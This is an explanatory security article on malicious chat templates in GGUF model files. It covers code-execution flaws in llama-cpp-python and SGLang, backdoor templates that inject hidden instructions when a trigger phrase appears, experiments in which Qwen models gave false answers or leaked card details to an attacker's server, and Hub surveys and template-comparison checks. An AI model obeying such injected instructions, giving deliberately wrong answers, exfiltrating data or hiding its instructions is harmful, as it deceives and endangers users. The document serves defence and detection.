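Old versions of the library used the template embedded in such a file, and so ran the code, only if the user had not chosen a chat format and the library could not guess one from the metadata. An altered template would probably not match any format the library knew, so users who relied on the default settings were exposed.

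Almost two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang, a program for serving models such as Qwen and DeepSeek to many users. SGLang's rerank endpoint, which applications call to sort documents by relevance to a query, rendered the model's template without a sandbox. CERT/CC published the flaw as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026.

*CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated summary from the security company Wiz, explains Qwen's part in the attack. Qwen3 has reranker models, which judge whether a document answers a query. SGLang recognised one by a sentence in its template, `The answer can only be "yes" or "no".` If an attacker put this sentence in a malicious template, SGLang would handle the file as a Qwen3 reranker. Once the server's owner had loaded the model, any request to the rerank endpoint would run the attacker's code. The request did not need a password, so servers open to the internet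 were at the greatest risk, even if they were used only for chat.

SGLang's developers did not respond to CERT/CC while it was preparing its notice, so the notice lists no fix. According to Wiz, the developers merged a fix on 29 April and included it in version 0.5.11. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), the official record of the flaw, links to the same code change. Wiz knew of a public program that exploits the flaw but of no confirmed attacker.

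The Hacker News (2026) adds that vLLM's developers dealt with a related problem, CVE-2025-61620, in late 2025, though its severity score was much lower, at 6.5. Three widely used programs have therefore had trouble with untrusted templates. Turning on Jinja's sandbox is the simple, well-known remedy for the two more serious flaws.

### The labels PAIT-GGUF-101 and GGUF-SSTI

Guardian reports this kind of template under the code PAIT-GGUF-101, which Palo Alto Networks defines as a GGUF model whose template contains potentially malicious code that will run when the model loads. JFrog's scanner has an equivalent label, which JFrog's *GGUF-SSTI* describes as an attempt to run code through template injection. Both descriptions make the danger sound more immediate than it was in llama-cpp-python, where the code ran when the library prepared a chat prompt.

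JFrog points out that the result depends on the software. The same malicious file would behave differently in each of these programs:

- llama-cpp-python 0.2.71 runs the attacker's code during a chat.
- llama-cpp-python 0.2.72 does not run it.
- SGLang before version 0.5.11 runs it if the template contains the reranker sentence and someone sends a rerank request.
- llama.cpp, the program for which GGUF was designed, has its own template engine in C++, so there are no Python objects for the template to reach.

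A warning of this kind is a good reason to delete the file, because a normal template doesn't need Python's internals. But the warning doesn't mean that a user with current software has been attacked. JFrog's page still describes CVE-2024-34359 as the only publicly known case in which a GGUF file leads to dangerous template injection, but that stopped being true when the SGLang flaw became public.

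Palo Alto Networks and JFrog each suggest a way for users to check a template. Palo Alto Networks provides a short program that renders the template in Jinja's sandbox and reports whether the sandbox raises a security error. The program supplies no messages, so it would miss an attack that starts only when a conversation contains a certain word. It also passes templates that raise any other error. Guardian's own test may be more thorough.

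JFrog recommends extracting the template and searching it for suspicious text such as `__class__`, `subprocess` and `os`. This works without running anything, but a plain search for `os` also matches harmless words such as "position", so someone has to read the results.

### Templates that add hidden instructions

A template can also do harm without leaving the sandbox. It writes the text that the model receives, so an attacker can use it to add instructions. Fogel, a researcher at the AI-security company Pillar Security, demonstrated this in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (July 2025). He altered the template in a GGUF copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini so that it added a hidden instruction whenever a user asked for HTML, the language of web pages. The model then put a malicious script in the page it wrote, but answered other requests normally.

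The Hub's scanners did not flag the file because the template used only ordinary Jinja conditions and text. A sandbox does not stop a template from adding a sentence to a prompt.

Fogel also found that the Hub's website displays the template of only the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could therefore put a clean template in that file and a malicious one in the popular 4-bit version. *Chat Template Editor*, a small application on the Hub, similarly warns users that Hugging Face's interface returns the template of one arbitrary GGUF file, which may differ from the templates in the others.

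Hugging Face replied on 13 June 2025 that this concerned how its website displays templates and was not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio, a popular program for running local models, loads embedded templates automatically. Its developers told Fogel that users are responsible for choosing trustworthy models. Pillar sells a product that checks templates, so it benefits from public concern about them. However, its description of what the scanners missed is consistent with what Palo Alto Networks and JFrog say they look for.

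#### Tests on Qwen models

Fogel then worked with researchers at Fujitsu on the larger study, which tested 18 models from seven families. Five of the models were versions of Qwen, and none was from DeepSeek. The researchers describe the altered template with a simple formula. Let *m* be the conversation, *T*(*m*) the prompt that the original template produces and *p* the hidden instruction. The altered template produces:

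- *p* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase
- *T*(*m*), if it does not

Without the trigger, the original and modified templates produce exactly the same prompt, so the model's behaviour doesn't reveal the change. The same is true of a learned backdoor, but this one leaves the weights untouched and consists of fewer than ten lines of readable text.

In the first experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions. Qwen2.5-7B gave these results:

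| Template | Correct answers without the trigger | Correct answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Altered | 92.2% | 9.8% |

The phrase and the altered template together made most of the answers wrong, though neither did any harm on its own. The answers were still fluent, and a reader who didn't know the subject would have had no reason to doubt them. For example, a Llama model under the same attack named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

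The other Qwen models varied widely:

| Model | Original template, no trigger | Altered template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The larger Qwen2.5 models obeyed the hidden instruction more often than the smaller ones. This fits the researchers' observation that models that follow instructions well are easier to misuse this way, though they did not establish a cause. A second experiment suggests that Qwen3 is less resistant than it may seem. In that experiment, the hidden instruction told the models to include a certain web address when a user asked for references. When the address was to appear openly in the answer, both Qwen3 models included it every time. No model produced the address without the trigger.

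Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-7B in four programs: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. With the altered template and the trigger, the model's accuracy was between 3.8% and 9.8% in all four. Patching the SSTI flaws would make no difference, because each program was running a valid template as intended.

The consequences are more serious when a model can act for the user. The researchers connected Qwen3-14B to browser-use, a program that lets a model control a web browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The words "Card Number" and "CVV" on the payment page triggered the altered template. In all four trials, the model sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase. In three trials without a payment page, it sent nothing. The published settings show that the researchers loaded the altered template from a separate file.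 A victim would instead receive it inside the GGUF file, which should produce the same prompt.

In AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for such systems, Qwen3-8B carried out the hidden instruction in 19.2% of cases, compared with 60.9% for a Mistral model and 68.9% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. However, it rarely refused, and most of the unsuccessful attacks failed for reasons that aren't dependable safeguards. In about 46% of them, its reasoning focused on the user's task and passed over the instruction. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, and in 15% it got the attacker's account number wrong.

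The researchers also uploaded several altered GGUF models to the Hub and later removed them. Their published evidence is a screenshot of one, a Phi-4 model, showing a completed scan with no warnings. The lack of warnings on that file therefore wasn't due to a missing scan, which is a common gap among GGUF revisions. The scan raised no warnings because none of the scanners was designed to judge the instructions in a template. The same reason applies to any template of this kind, although only this one example is documented.

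Attackers can use the same method outside GGUF. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack that adds an instruction to the chat template stored with a model's tokenizer. A copy of Qwen with harmless safetensors weights could therefore still contain a malicious template, although it would be easier to find than in a GGUF file because the Hub displays the tokenizer's text files.

### Surveys of public templates

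Three surveys have looked for malicious templates on the Hub. All of them saved time by not downloading the weights, since a GGUF file's metadata comes near the beginning.

Hugging Face did the earliest survey of GGUF chat templates in May 2024, in response to the llama-cpp-python flaw. Its *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) covered more than 116,000 GGUF models, about 40% of which included a template. Hugging Face rendered the templates in Jinja's sandbox and searched them for suspicious text. The search flagged about 70 models, but closer inspection found that only one was dangerous. It was a copy of Qwen1.5, the demonstration file from the researcher who had reported the flaw. The survey did not look for hidden instructions.

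In *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey by the data-analysis software company Splunk based on data from January 2026, Hodgkinson looked for hidden instructions in chat templates. He started from a list of 156,838 GGUF models with about 219,000 files. He read roughly the first 20 megabytes of each file and removed duplicates, which left about 50 different templates to inspect. He treated a template as concerning if it differed from the one shown in the repository, particularly if it added undisclosed instructions. The differences he found involved style or support for other software, and none of the templates were malicious, including those in Qwen and DeepSeek copies.

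This result is weaker than the number of models suggests. Hodgkinson's list averages 1.4 files per model, while Fogel and colleagues' count three months later averages about ten. If he read only one or two files from most repositories, he could have missed a malicious template in a later file. His number of templates is also surprisingly low. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) put the number of distinct templates on the Hub at around 2,600 in the same month. Hodgkinson may have grouped similar templates together, which could hide a malicious template that differs from a normal one by only a few lines.

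By contrast, *Canary* (2026), which covered 185,000 models and more than 130,000 templates, judged 24 templates malicious. Twenty contained code, including reverse shells, that would run in vulnerable software. The other four ran no code but changed the model's output under certain conditions.

Canary can detect this kind of attack even if nobody has typed the trigger, because it inspects each template without rendering it. It converts the template into a syntax tree, which represents its conditions, loops and expressions, and looks for suspicious combinations, such as a condition that checks the user's input followed by an added instruction.

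Canary's numbers are harder to trust than its method. Canary has no named author, and its summary identifies only one of the 24 models. Canary reports no false positives but describes its findings as "review prompts, not verdicts", so it is unclear how anyone confirmed that all 24 were malicious. Some may be demonstrations, as in Hugging Face's survey.

The model Canary identifies, n0ni/test-qwen2.5-7B, has a Qwen name. Its template inserts a link into the conversation and tells the model not to mention the hidden instructions. The word "test" in the name and the template's resemblance to Fogel and colleagues' experiment with web addresses suggest that someone was trying out the technique. Canary identifies no DeepSeek copies.

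By late November 2026, attackers were hiding instructions in chat templates as part of real attacks. The malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found, most of them with Qwen in their names, had templates altered this way. Hodgkinson's early 2026 conclusion that nobody was yet exploiting this weakness is therefore out of date, even if it was correct at the time.

### Comparing a copy's template with the official one

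A malicious template is much easier to find than a learned backdoor, because anyone can read it and compare it with the developer's version. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Extract the template from the exact GGUF file that the software will load. The template on the repository's page may belong to another file.
2. Get the official template from the developer's repository, if possible from a revision of about the same age as the copy.
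3. Compare the two texts. Fogel and colleagues published a script that compares the templates in two GGUF files by their SHA-256 hashes and lists every added or removed line.
4. Read the differences, especially conditions that depend on the user's words and any new text addressed to the model.

Suppose that someone has downloaded a GGUF copy of Qwen3-8B and finds that its template has one extra rule: if the conversation has no system message, write "Use metric units." as the system message. The hashes of the two templates differ, and the script lists the added lines. To see what they do, the user can render both templates on two short conversations:

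| Conversation | Prompt from the official template | Prompt from the copy |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks, "How tall is Mount Fuji?" | The question | "Use metric units.", then the question |
| The system message is "Answer in French." and the user asks the same question | The system message, then the question | The same |

This change is harmless, though it might annoy someone who wanted the height in feet. The added text is short and easy to understand, doesn't depend on what the user asks, and contains no instruction to conceal anything.

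Now suppose the rule applies only when the user's message contains the word "recipe". Both conversations in the table would produce identical prompts, and a user who compared only the prompts would conclude that the templates were the same. The rule is still harmless, but it has the same structure as a hidden backdoor, and the user would have to compare the templates' text to find it.

*ggufdoctor* is an open-source tool for checking GGUF templates. The command `ggufdoctor model.gguf --compare-upstream Qwen/Qwen3-8B` renders the copy's template and the official one on ten fixed conversations and reports any differences between the prompts. It is good at finding accidental faults, but it would miss a change triggered by a phrase that is not in those conversations. Comparing the text of the templates avoids this problem but also reports changes in spacing and other details that have no effect.

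Differences between the prompts are also common. In September 2026, ggufdoctor's developer surveyed 400 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories, with at most two from each publisher. The tool could compare 185 of them with the original model, and 26 of these (14.1%) produced a different prompt. Most of the differences affected how the model receives tool descriptions. The 26 included two copies of Qwen3-Coder and the GGUF version of Qwen2.5-3B that Alibaba's own team published. A difference is therefore not evidence of an attack, but it is a reason to read the template.

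The other 215 repositories had no usable original. In 71 cases the uploader had not named the base model, and in 59 the named model was no longer on the Hub. Another 21 came from models whose developers publish no template.

Users who don't want to judge the differences can avoid the copy's template. The llama.cpp server accepts a template from a separate file, so they can save the official Qwen3 template and use it with someone else's compressed weights. But DeepSeek's V4 has no official chat template, so any template in a GGUF copy is someone else's work, and the user has to read all of it.
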